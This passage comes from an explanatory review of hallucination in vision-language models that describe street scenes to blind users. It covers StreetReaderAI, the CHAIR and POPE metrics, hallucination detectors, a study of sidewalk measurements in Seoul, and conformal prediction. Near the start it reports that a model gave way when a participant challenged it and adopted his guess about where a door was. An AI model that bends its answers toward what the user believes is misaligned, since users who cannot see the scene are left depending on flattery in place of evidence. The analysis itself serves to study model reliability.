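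Challenging the model can also make it change its answer. One participant asked about a café door and was told that it was directly in front of him, not to his left or right. He replied that he thought the intersection was in front of him. The model's next answer agreed with him and put the door slightly to the left. The new answer may have been better, but it was based on the same picture, and the participant got it only because he already had an idea of the layout and mentioned it.

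Checking an object from a new angle is more useful than repeating the same question. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) takes three or four photographs of an object from different angles and believes it is a bottle if he hears "bottle" three times. Suppose someone did the same with the bike rack, starting a new session each time, and each answer had an independent 7 in 11 chance of being right. The majority of three answers would be right 70 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a single answer. But the three would disagree in 69 per cent of cases, which would warn her not to rely on any of them, and all three would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a rack that is hard to see from one panorama may also be hard to see from the next.

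### Why the system seemed accurate

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of the information at 5.7 for investigating places and 5.5 for the virtual walks. They rated its value higher, at 6.4 and 6.1. One man called the system pretty accurate but added, "I don't have vision so I don't really know". Another had noticed no hallucinated answers, "as far as I know". Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, likewise concluded that users rated the answers as accurate but had difficulty telling whether a given answer was correct.

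The participants' overall rating of 5.7 out of 7 doesn't show that they judged the system well. It has no common scale with the 86.3 per cent, and it can't show whether people trusted the correct answers more than the wrong ones. They seem not to have done so on the bike rack question, at least, since those who heard the false answer generally repeated it.

The ratings seem to have been based partly on the model's readiness to answer. The man who had noticed no hallucinations also remarked that there were "so few things" the system seemed unable to answer, and Froehlich and colleagues think this readiness increased trust. If they are right, a system that declined to answer more often might seem worse even though it made fewer errors.

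Froehlich and colleagues suggest that hearing map data alongside the image descriptions also influenced how accurate the whole system seemed. Street names and business locations are mostly right, and a user who repeatedly hears them confirmed may come to trust a sentence about a bike rack, which comes from the image alone.

Experiments in other fields offer some support for this. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an automated aid of different reliability. The participants formed one impression of the whole system rather than judging each aid separately. The same could happen with StreetReaderAI. Suppose half of what a user hears comes from the map and is right 98 per cent of the time, and half comes from the picture and is right 80 per cent of the time. Overall, what she hears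 is right 89 per cent of the time. If she applies that figure to everything, she trusts the picture nine percentage points too much and the map nine points too little.

People do not always blend their impressions so completely. In Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, participants searched a simulated building with two helpers of unequal reliability. They adjusted to each helper's performance, but the reliability of one still biased their view of the other. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether they thought the helpers were humans, similar robots or different robots. A bad picture description might therefore make users trust the map less, instead of the map making them trust the description more. Neither experiment involved blind users or street descriptions, and nobody has measured the effect in StreetReaderAI.

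### Map data as a check

One participant caught the model in an error because the two sources disagreed. He asked about the Mexican restaurant, and the chat told him there was none nearby. As he turned on the spot, a status message listed it among the places around him. The model receives the list of nearby places as well, so it had probably denied a restaurant that was named in its own input. (Elsewhere the paper says that the model denied a restaurant "in front of" the participant, which would be a smaller mistake if he was facing the wrong way.)

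He said afterwards that "she", meaning the AI, had got confused about the restaurant, but that "when I was spinning around, she did a great job". At least some of what he heard while turning was status messages, which come from the map and have a male voice. If he meant those, he was crediting the model with information from the map, even though he had just used the map to catch the model's error.

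Another participant suspected that the tool was hallucinating and checked by using the keys for the current road and nearby places. This is a much better check than repeating the question, because those keys bypass the model. Similarly, a participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scans the barcode on a can of beans, then checks whether the AI also describes it as beans.

The two voices should make such checks easier, but they only partly separate the sources, because the chat uses map data in its own answers and the female voice reads out information from both. Anyone who turns off the built-in voices and uses a screen reader instead presumably hears everything in one voice. In a shorter paper on the same study, *Making Street View Accessible Using Context-Aware Multimodal AI*, Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025) conclude that users "had no way to discern truth"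 when the sources contradicted each other. That seems too strong for someone who knows which source is which and that the map is usually more reliable, although a contradiction alone doesn't prove which source is wrong.

The map side does make mistakes. StreetReaderAI calculates where roads intersect, and it treats a bridge over another road as an intersection. It took one participant to the wrong one of two Chick-fil-A branches a few miles apart on the same street, and he recognised the mistake from the description. Another landed behind his father's apartment building instead of in front of it. Both men knew the places, as did the participant who heard a description of his own home and realised that the photograph dated from when it still had a garage.

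The age of a photograph is harder to notice in an unfamiliar place. All the participants had learnt which key gives the photograph's date, but at the end of the study only a few said they had thought about how old the photograph was. If the model describes a shop that is missing from the map, the model may be wrong, or the shop may have closed since the photograph was taken.

Jain and colleagues propose that future systems check descriptions against map data, which could work well for shops and street names. Liu and colleagues built a map that people explore with a finger on a laptop trackpad while asking questions of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a test before their user study, the model's answers matched the map on 98 per cent of questions about whether a place was on it, but on only 83.0 per cent of all 393 questions. Supplying good map data therefore does not guarantee that a model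 will use it correctly. Users could, however, check a spoken direction by moving a finger towards the place.

The larger limitation is that StreetReaderAI's lists of nearby places cover businesses and landmarks, but not the bike rack or the benches in the distance. The photograph is often the only source for these, as it is for kerb ramps and obstacles on the pavement. This is why people want street-level imagery, but it also means that the map cannot be used to check many of the answers that most need checking.

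### Why 86.3 and 72 per cent cannot be ranked

The StreetReaderAI and SceneScout studies measured such different things that the gap between their figures, 86.3 per cent and 72 per cent, is weak evidence of which system is more reliable.

| | StreetReaderAI | SceneScout |
|---|---|---|
| What was graded | Chat answers | Sentences in descriptions |
| Who chose the topic | Mostly the user, within set tasks | Mostly the prompt and the model |
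| Undecided cases | Model abstained (6.6%) | Grader could not tell (6%) |
| Model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Marking | Notes during sessions, then logs and video | Sentence by sentence, against images and map data |
| Places | Mostly four | Downtown areas of nine US cities |

StreetReaderAI was graded by the answer and SceneScout by the sentence, and that difference alone could account for much of the gap. An answer saying there are swings makes one claim, while a SceneScout sentence can make five. Excluding abstentions, 7.6 per cent of StreetReaderAI's answers were wrong or partly wrong, compared with 22 per cent of SceneScout's sentences. If each SceneScout sentence made three independent claims, each with an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, 22 per cent of the sentences would contain an error. The two systems would then be about equally accurate per claim. This is only an illustration,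 because many chat answers also made several claims and neither study counted them.

Targeted questions can also be easier or harder for a model than a general description. Asking whether there is a bench directs the model to one object, whereas a general description requires it to choose among everything on the street. But users can also ask about small or distant things that a description would have skipped. Some of StreetReaderAI's questions, such as those about the nearest intersection, could be answered from map data without an image. SceneScout's sentences could draw on map data too, and neither paper reports a separate score for claims that depended on the image.

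The undecided groups are similar in size but differ in kind. In StreetReaderAI the model declined to answer and the user knew it, whereas in SceneScout the model made a statement that the grader could not verify and the user heard it like any other. Leaving out both groups raises the share marked correct to 92.4 per cent for StreetReaderAI and about 77 per cent for SceneScout. If partly correct statements also count as correct, the figures become 95.8 and about 91 per cent. These changes in how the same marks are counted shrink the gap between the two systems from 14 points to four or five.

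The grading method could also affect the numbers. SceneScout graded every sentence in a sample, which seems more likely to catch a wrong adjective than noting errors during a live conversation.

Both models are also out of date as guides to what people can use now. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google began rolling out Guided Vision, a feature for blind and low-vision users, in October. Guided Vision describes what a phone's camera is pointing at, not Street View panoramas, so the StreetReaderAI result doesn't directly apply to it. To compare how well the two models describe streets, someone would have to give both the same panoramas, map data and questions, and have the same people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

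## Automatic tests for invented objects, applied to a street

Both street-view studies relied on people to judge what a model had written, and people would have to repeat that work to grade a newer model. Researchers who study invented objects in ordinary photographs can use a program instead. It compares the model's text, or its answers to simple questions, with a list of what the photograph contains. Such programs can score thousands of images without a human reader, but they were not designed for street crossings.

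### CHAIR: counting the objects in a caption

The most popular of these measures is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

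The photographs come from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined every object of 80 common kinds. The program splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It skips any word that doesn't match one of the 80 kinds. The program counts an object as real if the COCO labels include it or if one of the human-written captions for the photograph mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and human captions leave out much of what is visible.

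Between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of the captions from systems tested in 2018 contained an invented object. The most common was a dining table, often after the word "sitting". One system described a woman on her phone as sitting on a bench that was not there. Invented objects tended to come late in the caption, on average as the sixth word of a nine-word sentence.

### POPE: asking about one object at a time

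CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the caption request. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the LLaVA model for "a short caption", 10.5 per cent of its object mentions were invented, compared with 18.8 per cent when they asked for "a brief description". They therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. POPE uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

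POPE uses 500 COCO photographs, with six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. It has three sets of questions, which differ only in how the absent objects were chosen. The last column below shows how often InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in 2023, said "yes" to an absent object. These rates are calculated from its published recall and its overall share of "yes" answers.

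| Set | Absent objects | Possible choices for a street | Wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Zebra, toaster, surfboard | 16% |
| Popular | The commonest in the whole collection | Chair, dining table, cup | 31% |
| Adversarial | Those that most often occur with the objects in this photograph | Truck, bus, bench | 45% |

The adversarial set comes closest to plausible errors because it consists of objects that such a scene usually contains. Models also tend to invent such objects in their own captions. Li and colleagues found that, in photographs containing a car, 60 to 76 per cent of the objects that four models invented were among the ten that most often appear with cars in COCO.

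### One description, scored twice

Suppose a model writes this about the crossing that the blind woman is planning to use:

> Two cars are waiting at a traffic light while a man crosses. There is a pedestrian signal on the far corner. A pharmacy is on your left, with a bench outside. The sign on the corner reads Main Street.

The cars, the traffic light and the man are real. There is no pedestrian signal and no bench, the pharmacy is on the right, and the sign reads "Marne Street". The description also leaves out a fire hydrant and the flight of steps up to the pharmacy door. (The photograph is as imaginary as the description.)

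To calculate CHAIR, the program picks out the caption words that are on its list, here "cars", "traffic light", "man" and "bench", and checks them against the record. Only the bench is missing from the photograph. One invented mention out of four gives a CHAIR_i of 25 per cent, and the invented bench makes this one faulty caption in CHAIR_s. If the model had left out the bench, both scores would have been a perfect zero, despite the false pedestrian signal, the pharmacy on the wrong side and the wrong street name.

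POPE ignores the description and questions the model directly. Suppose the six questions and answers are these:

| Is there a ... in the image? | Truth | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic light | Yes | Yes |
| Fire hydrant | Yes | No |
| Bench | No | Yes |
| Truck | No | No |
| Bus | No | No |

Four of the six answers are right, so accuracy is 67 per cent. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, is two out of three. Recall, the share of present objects that the model recognises, is also two out of three. POPE's main score combines them:

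F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

A model that answered "yes" to every question would have a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 67 per cent. This weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues showed that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 per cent when they reworded the question, but LLaVA was answering "yes" to 95 to 99 per cent of the questions, so its score could hardly change.

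POPE does have one clear advantage over CHAIR in that it can detect false negatives. The model loses a point on POPE for answering "no" about the fire hydrant, but CHAIR doesn't penalize it for leaving the hydrant out. Most of StreetReaderAI's wrong answers were false negatives.

### What 80 labels leave out

| Problem in the example | CHAIR | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bench | Counted | Caught if a question names it |
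| Invented pedestrian signal | Skipped | No such question |
| Pharmacy on the wrong side | Skipped | No such question |
| "Marne" misread as "Main" | Skipped | No such question |
| Steps left out | Skipped | No such question |
| Hydrant left out | Skipped | Caught if the model denies it |

The 80 COCO categories, which *CoLLaVO* (2024) lists in full, include people, dogs, several kinds of vehicle and five pieces of street furniture: traffic light, fire hydrant, stop sign, parking meter and bench. They do not include kerb ramps, tactile paving, pedestrian signals, crosswalks, steps or doors. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the dataset's creators voted on 272 candidate categories, drawn partly from older datasets and partly from an experiment in which young children named objects from memory.

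CHAIR can also misjudge street objects that are on its list. Its synonyms are based on a list in *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), which treats "street light" as a traffic light and "street sign" as a stop sign. CHAIR may therefore count a correctly reported street sign as an invented stop sign, unless a human caption for the photograph also mentions a street sign. "Bike" counts as a bicycle, so a mention of an empty bike rack could be scored as an invented bicycle. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to remove "orange" from their analysis because the program kept mistaking the colour for the fruit. It would presumably have made the same mistake with the orange construction barriers that SceneScout described.

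Negation is a more serious problem. A program that only looks up words will count "There is no bench" as a mention of a bench. If the street has no bench, the description is correct, but the program records an invented object. If the street has one, the description is wrong, but the program records a correct mention. SceneScout was prompted to write sentences about what was absent, so this could distort its score substantially.

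The POPE method, at least, can be used with objects outside COCO's list. Someone with a set of crossing photographs, each labelled for features such as kerb ramps, tactile paving and pedestrian signals, could work out which features usually occur together and then ask a model about the ones missing from each photograph. "Is there a pedestrian signal in the image?" would be an adversarial question for a photograph showing marked crosswalks and a traffic light for cars but no pedestrian signal. The labels would have to be reliable, so small or hidden features might need checking on site. Testing positions would need separate questions, such as whether the pharmacy is on the left.

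### Newer models and longer captions

Chen, Yang and colleagues used CHAIR to label the objects in captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. They counted only the first mention of each object.

| Model | Share of objects invented |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% |

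The first three date from 2023, and the three newer ones all do better. But at 15.1 per cent, about one object in seven was still not in the photograph, at least according to CHAIR. Models have not got worse since 2018, even though only 5.4 to 12.9 per cent of object mentions were invented then. Captions in 2018 were about nine words long and named only the most obvious things, whereas these models write several sentences and include smaller objects, where mistakes are more likely.

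Differences in caption length make studies hard to compare. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* that a model can lower its CHAIR score simply by writing less. They stopped captions at 140 tokens, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allowed 512. Jana and colleagues also measured LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that 13.0 per cent of its object mentions were invented, about half the rate in the table. LLaVA's score therefore differs more between two studies than LLaVA's and Gemma's scores differ within one. Counting every mention probably explains part of the gap, since captions are likely to repeat real objects more often than invented ones.

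All six models in the table are small enough to run on modest hardware, while the commercial models behind most street-view tools are much larger. CHAIR counts only invented objects, so it would overrate a model like GPT-5.2, which mostly erred in DO-Bench by denying objects that were present. As invented objects become rarer, a low CHAIR score is weaker evidence that a description is reliable.

COCO photographs may also be easier for these models than street panoramas. Li and colleagues note that developers built much of the models' visual training data from COCO. When Rohrbach and colleagues tested one captioning system on pairs of objects it had not seen together in training, the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent. A picture taken from a camera car's roof and cropped to 640 pixels is probably even less familiar to the models.

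### Marking the exact words

A score for a whole model doesn't help a reader decide which part of a description to doubt. For that, a program would have to mark the words that are wrong and cover more than 80 kinds of object.

Park, Kim and Kim (2025) built *HalLoc*, a training set for this purpose, from 155,953 short answers, sentences and captions. GPT-4 inserted something false into nearly all of them, and each false word is labelled as an object, attribute, relationship or scene error. Many of the insertions are designed to be plausible. For instance, a shelf might become a "glass shelf" in a photograph that has a glass window. People checked 300 of the texts and agreed with 91 per cent of the labels, so some of the words labelled as errors are correct.

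Park and colleagues then trained a small detector that gives every word a probability of being false. In captions, where only about one word in twenty was false, its F1 was 0.68 for objects, 0.64 for attributes, 0.71 for relationships and 0.76 for scenes. A third of the object words it flagged were correct, and it missed 30 per cent of the false ones. In the same captions, CHAIR found only 8 per cent of the false object words, and 97 per cent of its flags were false alarms. Most of the inserted objects were presumably not among COCO's 80 object categories.

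They also tried using a model's word probabilities as a warning, on the theory that a model assigns lower probabilities to words it makes up. In captions, this gave an F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.71 for the detector across all types of error. A model can evidently assign a high probability to a false word, as one would expect if "pedestrian" makes "signal" likely.

HalLoc's error types include position, so they would cover the pharmacy on the wrong side, but none covers a misread sign. GPT-4 also inserted the artificial errors, and their style may differ from that of the surrounding text. A detector that learnt to notice this difference would do worse on a real description, where the same model wrote both the true and the false words.

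### SHROOM-Visions

A shared task is a contest in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same hidden data. SHROOM-Visions asked teams to mark the false parts of texts about images, and drew 623 submissions from 27 teams (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026). The task's five error categories fit a street rather better than HalLoc's. In the crossing example, the bench and the pedestrian signal are inventions, "Main Street" is misread text, and the pharmacy's position would probably count as a mischaracterisation. The remaining categories are miscounting and "other", and omissions do not count as errors.

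The data come from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 18,400 texts from five models in four languages. They added 1,600 texts with deliberate mistakes, because a test based only on today's models becomes outdated when those models do. People wrote 400 of these, and the remaining 1,200 are machine translations into the other three languages, which people checked and corrected. The photographs are not of ordinary streets, and many show oddities such as a three-legged cat or come with a question that assumes something false. The number of errors in the data therefore doesn't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

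Three annotators marked each text. They counted any factual claim they could not verify from the image as false, but not cautious wording such as "it looks like". Under these rules, "audible signals" would always be an error in a description of a still photograph, whereas SceneScout's grader could have marked it "cannot tell".

Systems had to give every character a probability of being part of an error. One score was the correlation between these probabilities and the share of annotators who had marked each character. Another was the overlap between the marked passages:

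IoU = characters marked by both / characters marked by either

Suppose the annotators mark "pedestrian signal" (17 characters) and a system marks "a pedestrian signal on the far corner" (37 characters). The IoU is 17/37, or 0.46, even though the system has found the right error. The best systems averaged an IoU of 0.51 across the four languages, and the best in English scored 0.48. The best average correlation was 0.58, which fell to 0.46 when systems also had to name the right category.

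These averages mix near misses like this one with complete failures and with texts that had no errors to find, so they do not mean that systems found about half of the errors. Annotators found nothing wrong in 15.5 to 25.5 per cent of the test texts, depending on the language, while the systems marked nothing in 30.7 to 46.0 per cent, so the systems passed many faulty texts as clean. A blind reader might reasonably assume that a description with no warnings had been checked, and be less careful with it than if there had been no detector.

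An alternative is to ask another general-purpose model to judge the texts. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 choose a category, or "none", for each text, and counted its choice as right if even one of the three annotators agreed. By that generous standard, it was right on 66 per cent of the human-written texts and 46 to 57 per cent of the model-written texts, depending on the model. On texts it had written itself, it was right only 54 per cent of the time.

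### Warning signs inside the model

Another group of detectors uses signals from inside the model as it writes, such as how much attention it gives the image at each word. They need no second model and add almost no delay, which would suit a tool that answers in under a second. Jana and colleagues sorted about 3,000 object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B by attention to the image. About 28 per cent of the objects were invented in the group with the least attention, compared with 9 to 12 per cent in the other groups. The researchers then built a correction that pushes the model back towards the image when attention drops. It lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 47.8 to 40.0 per cent, and the captions still mentioned nearly as many of the real objects.

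Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether such signals hold up under new conditions. They compared seven detectors on the six models in the table above using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen invented object a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector averaged 81.3 per cent. They also tested a rule that ignores the image and the meaning of the words, and gives an object a higher suspicion score the later it appears in the caption. Its AUROC was 79.7 per cent.

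Judging an object by how late it appears in the caption works because models usually start with large, obvious things and leave small or doubtful ones until the end. Several of the detectors measured much the same thing. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, its suspicion score fell. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text to separate the effect of position from that of meaning. For the two detectors based on attention, position alone explained 93 and 98 per cent of the fall. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, these two also did almost as well when the researchers swapped the photograph for a blank grey image, so they can hardly have been checking the caption against the picture. Jana and colleagues used a related attention signal, which may have the same weakness.

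A prompt can easily change the order in which a model mentions objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which they think could be useful when describing scenes to blind people. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, invented objects then appeared much earlier in the descriptions, and the two attention-based detectors performed close to chance. A street-view tool could easily cause the same problem, for example by mentioning kerb ramps and signals before buildings because pedestrians need them most.

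Detectors that read the model's internal signals were clearly better than those that used only its output probabilities at finding objects the model would have named even without a picture. They had no such advantage for errors that depended on the image, which on a street would include mistaking a distant pole for a traffic signal. Combining all seven detectors with word position raised AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 83 to 89 per cent, so the detectors provide some information beyond position. But an outside developer who uses a commercial model through its normal interface usually cannot see its internal signals, and has access to the output probabilities at most.

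These results are of little use for short answers. When a model wrongly says "No, there is no bike rack", there is no long caption in which an object could appear late, and the error is a denial. The experiments tested only objects that the model had claimed to see.

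## Sidewalks in Seoul: consistent answers compared with field measurements

The automatic tests compare a model's words with labels on a photograph, so nobody has to visit the street. For *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) photographed sidewalks in Seoul, measured them with instruments and asked four vision-language models to estimate the same measurements from the photographs. They put each question to each model 30 times, so their results also show whether consistent answers are more likely to be accurate.

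### What the researchers measured

The team took 514 photographs in July 2026 around a tower for older people, a hospital, a kindergarten and a centre for blind people. They held a phone one metre above the ground in the middle of the walking path, so the pictures show the street from the sidewalk rather than from a camera car in the road. Then they surveyed each spot for four features that Korean guidelines regulate.

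| Feature | Measured with | Korean standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width clear of fixed obstacles | Laser distance meter | At least 2.0 m (1.5 m where space is short) | Average 2.97 m, with 34% of images below 2.0 m |
| Lengthwise slope | Field instruments | At most 3.18° (4.76° on difficult terrain) | Standard deviation 2.60° |
| Cross slope, the tilt from edge to edge | Field instruments | At most 1.15° (2.29° on difficult terrain) | Standard deviation 2.42° |
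| Surface condition | One researcher's grade, A to E | C or better | 80% grade A, none grade E |

The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The prompts required a single number, or a single letter for the surface, with no explanation. Each request was separate, so a model had no access to its earlier answers. The answers varied because a model picks each token partly by chance.

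Lieu and colleagues dropped a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, after a trial on ten images. For each image, it gave the same width all 30 times, and its estimates were about as close to the measurements as the other models' were. They attributed the identical answers to how the service was set up at the time. Repeating a question to that service would have produced perfect agreement without showing whether the answer was right.

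### What the spread of 30 answers was worth

For each image, the researchers took the range of the middle 90 per cent of a model's answers, roughly from the second lowest to the second highest. If the spread of the answers matched the model's real uncertainty, this range would contain the measured value about 90 per cent of the time. It contained the value 17 to 47 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the feature.

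The researchers then looked only at the quarter of images with the narrowest intervals, where the model agreed with itself most closely.

| Feature | Intervals that contained the measured value, all images | Intervals that missed it, most consistent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 37–46% | 77–90% |
| Lengthwise slope | 33–47% | 53–85% |
| Cross slope | 17–40% | Up to 96% |

The 96 per cent figure is for GPT-5.2, whose cross-slope intervals missed the field measurement about 60 per cent of the time across all images. For width, the intervals in the most consistent quarter were on average less than half a metre long. Someone who saw 30 answers within half a metre of each other would reasonably conclude that the model's estimates were accurate to within half a metre, and would be wrong at least three times out of four.

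Part of this pattern arises because a narrow interval is less likely than a wide one to contain the measured value. GPT-5.2's typical answer for width was 0.40 metres too high, so an interval that reaches only 0.25 metres either side of it will usually miss the measured width. The table therefore shows that close agreement between answers did not come with a correspondingly small error, but not that the models were less accurate on the images where they were most consistent. Lieu and colleagues don't report the size of the errors on those images separately.

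### How a model repeats the same mistake

Each time a model is asked the same question, its answer is drawn from the same probabilities. If most of the probability is on answers near 2.8 metres for a sidewalk that measures 2.0 metres, then 30 answers will cluster near 2.8. Repetition reveals random errors, which vary between answers, but not a systematic error, which shifts every answer in the same direction.

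All four models overestimated sidewalk width, with InternVL3.5-8B furthest off, typically by 1.05 metres. Lieu and colleagues suspect that the models estimate the whole paved strip between kerb and building, whereas the field measurement covers only the part clear of poles, benches and other fixed objects. They suggest testing this with a prompt that defines width as the clear passage. A longer prompt in their own trial gave a similar instruction, telling the models to leave out obstacles such as poles and benches. It changed the answers, but the researchers don't report whether the estimates rose or fell.

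If that explanation is right, the picture contains one obvious wrong answer, which a model can reach repeatedly. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a much simpler task, in which six models each had to follow one wire in a diagram and name the coloured dots along it. GPT-5.4 got 51.8 per cent of the traces right. Starting on the correct wire and then switching to a neighbouring one accounted for between 40 and 54 per cent of all the errors.

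A model can also be consistent because it hardly uses the picture. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) compared five model set-ups that answer questions about chest X-rays. Those that changed their answers least when the question was reworded were also the most likely to give the same answer with the X-ray removed. In Seoul, Gemini 3 Flash estimated nearly every cross slope as close to zero. Its intervals for cross slope averaged only 0.71 degrees wide and missed the measured value on 83 per cent of images.

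Better models may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models of different sizes questions about science and trivia. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors therefore couldn't be detected by repeating the question. The models were text-only and date from 2024, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with street photographs. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

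Different models seldom shared these errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. That is encouraging for tools that compare descriptions from several models, but the Seoul results are less encouraging. All four models overestimated width, and three made the same mistake about the surface, usually grading perfect paving B. Models can agree on a wrong answer when they misinterpret the question in the same way.

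### When agreement is worth something

Lieu and colleagues conclude that consistent answers provide no evidence of correctness, which is too strong as a general rule. Other studies have found that agreement can be a useful sign. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made tiny changes to images, such as shifting them sideways by up to 16 pixels, and reworded the questions. The shifts alone changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19 per cent of the images. Answers that stayed the same despite the changes were much more likely to be correct.

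Two differences help explain the contrast. Rosenfeld and colleagues used questions with a few fixed answers, such as yes or no, and a guessing model can easily switch between them. They also changed the input, which is a tougher test than repeating the same question about the same picture. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compared the two approaches on charts, which a program can redraw in a new style without changing the data. For all three models tested, agreement across redrawn charts predicted correctness better than agreement across repeated answers about one chart.

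Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement proves that an answer is right. Let P be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and b the probability of its most common wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answers are spread out enough that

b ≤ (1 − P) / L

for some number L of at least 1. Then b can never exceed 1/L, so any answer that the model gives with a probability above 1/L must be the right one. If the errors divide evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and agreement above 50 per cent is enough. If they all fall on one wrong answer, L is 1 and no amount of agreement is enough. On the charts that the models mostly misread, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which would require agreement of 67 to 75 per cent.

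Calculating L requires knowing the right answers, so a blind reader can't use this rule directly. A developer could estimate L from photographs with known answers and apply the threshold to similar photographs. For the condition of Seoul's sidewalks, the threshold would be close to 100 per cent for three of the models, because nearly all their wrong answers on perfect paving were the same grade.

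### Conformal prediction with 19 photographs

Lieu and colleagues did not discard the models' answers. They used a statistical method called conformal prediction to turn them into intervals that contain the true value as often as promised. The idea is to see how wrong a model was on cases with known answers and to allow for errors of that size on new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general recipe, which for sidewalk width has four steps:

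1. Collect n photographs of sidewalks whose width someone has measured. These are the calibration images.
2. Have the model estimate each width, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose the share α of misses that you can accept, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new photograph, report the model's estimate plus or minus q.

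Suppose a city has 19 calibration images and wants intervals that are right 90 per cent of the time. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. In metres, the sorted errors (invented for this example) are:

0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, **1.1**, 1.6

The eighteenth is 1.1, so if the model estimates that a new sidewalk is 2.4 metres wide, the city reports 1.3 to 3.5 metres.

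If the new photograph is no different in kind from the 19 others, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval misses only if the new error is larger than the eighteenth known one, which puts it in nineteenth or twentieth place, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. This holds even if the model is bad. A bad model makes larger errors on the calibration images, so q grows and the intervals get longer.

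The argument does require exchangeability, which means that the order of the photographs carries no information and the new one could just as well have been among the 19. A city breaks this assumption if it calibrates on flat shopping streets and then uses the result on a steep hillside, or if it calibrates on carefully framed pictures and then accepts whatever residents send in. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the simplest justification for the method also assumes that any data used to build the model are independent of both the calibration data and the new case.

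The 90 per cent is also an average over all possible sets of calibration images, so intervals based on one small set may be right less often. With 19 images, a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives about a 1 in 12 chance that the intervals will be right less than 80 per cent of the time. They recommend about 1,000 images for most purposes. A 99 per cent interval is impossible with 19 images, because k would be 20 and there are only 19 errors.

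The guarantee covers all sidewalks taken together, not each kind of sidewalk. Intervals could be wrong for every sidewalk in the narrowest tenth, where wheelchair users need them to be right, and still be right 90 per cent of the time overall if they were right for all the others.

### Why a metre either way rarely settles the question

The Seoul version starts from the interval of 30 answers instead of a single estimate, and moves its ends until the interval contains the measured value often enough on the calibration images. Lieu and colleagues calibrated on half of the photographs and tested on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. For width and both slopes, the corrected intervals contained the measured value 90 to 92 per cent of the time for every model. The random splits helped raise this rate, because photographs of the same sidewalk could land in both halves. The rate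 would probably be lower in a district nobody has measured.

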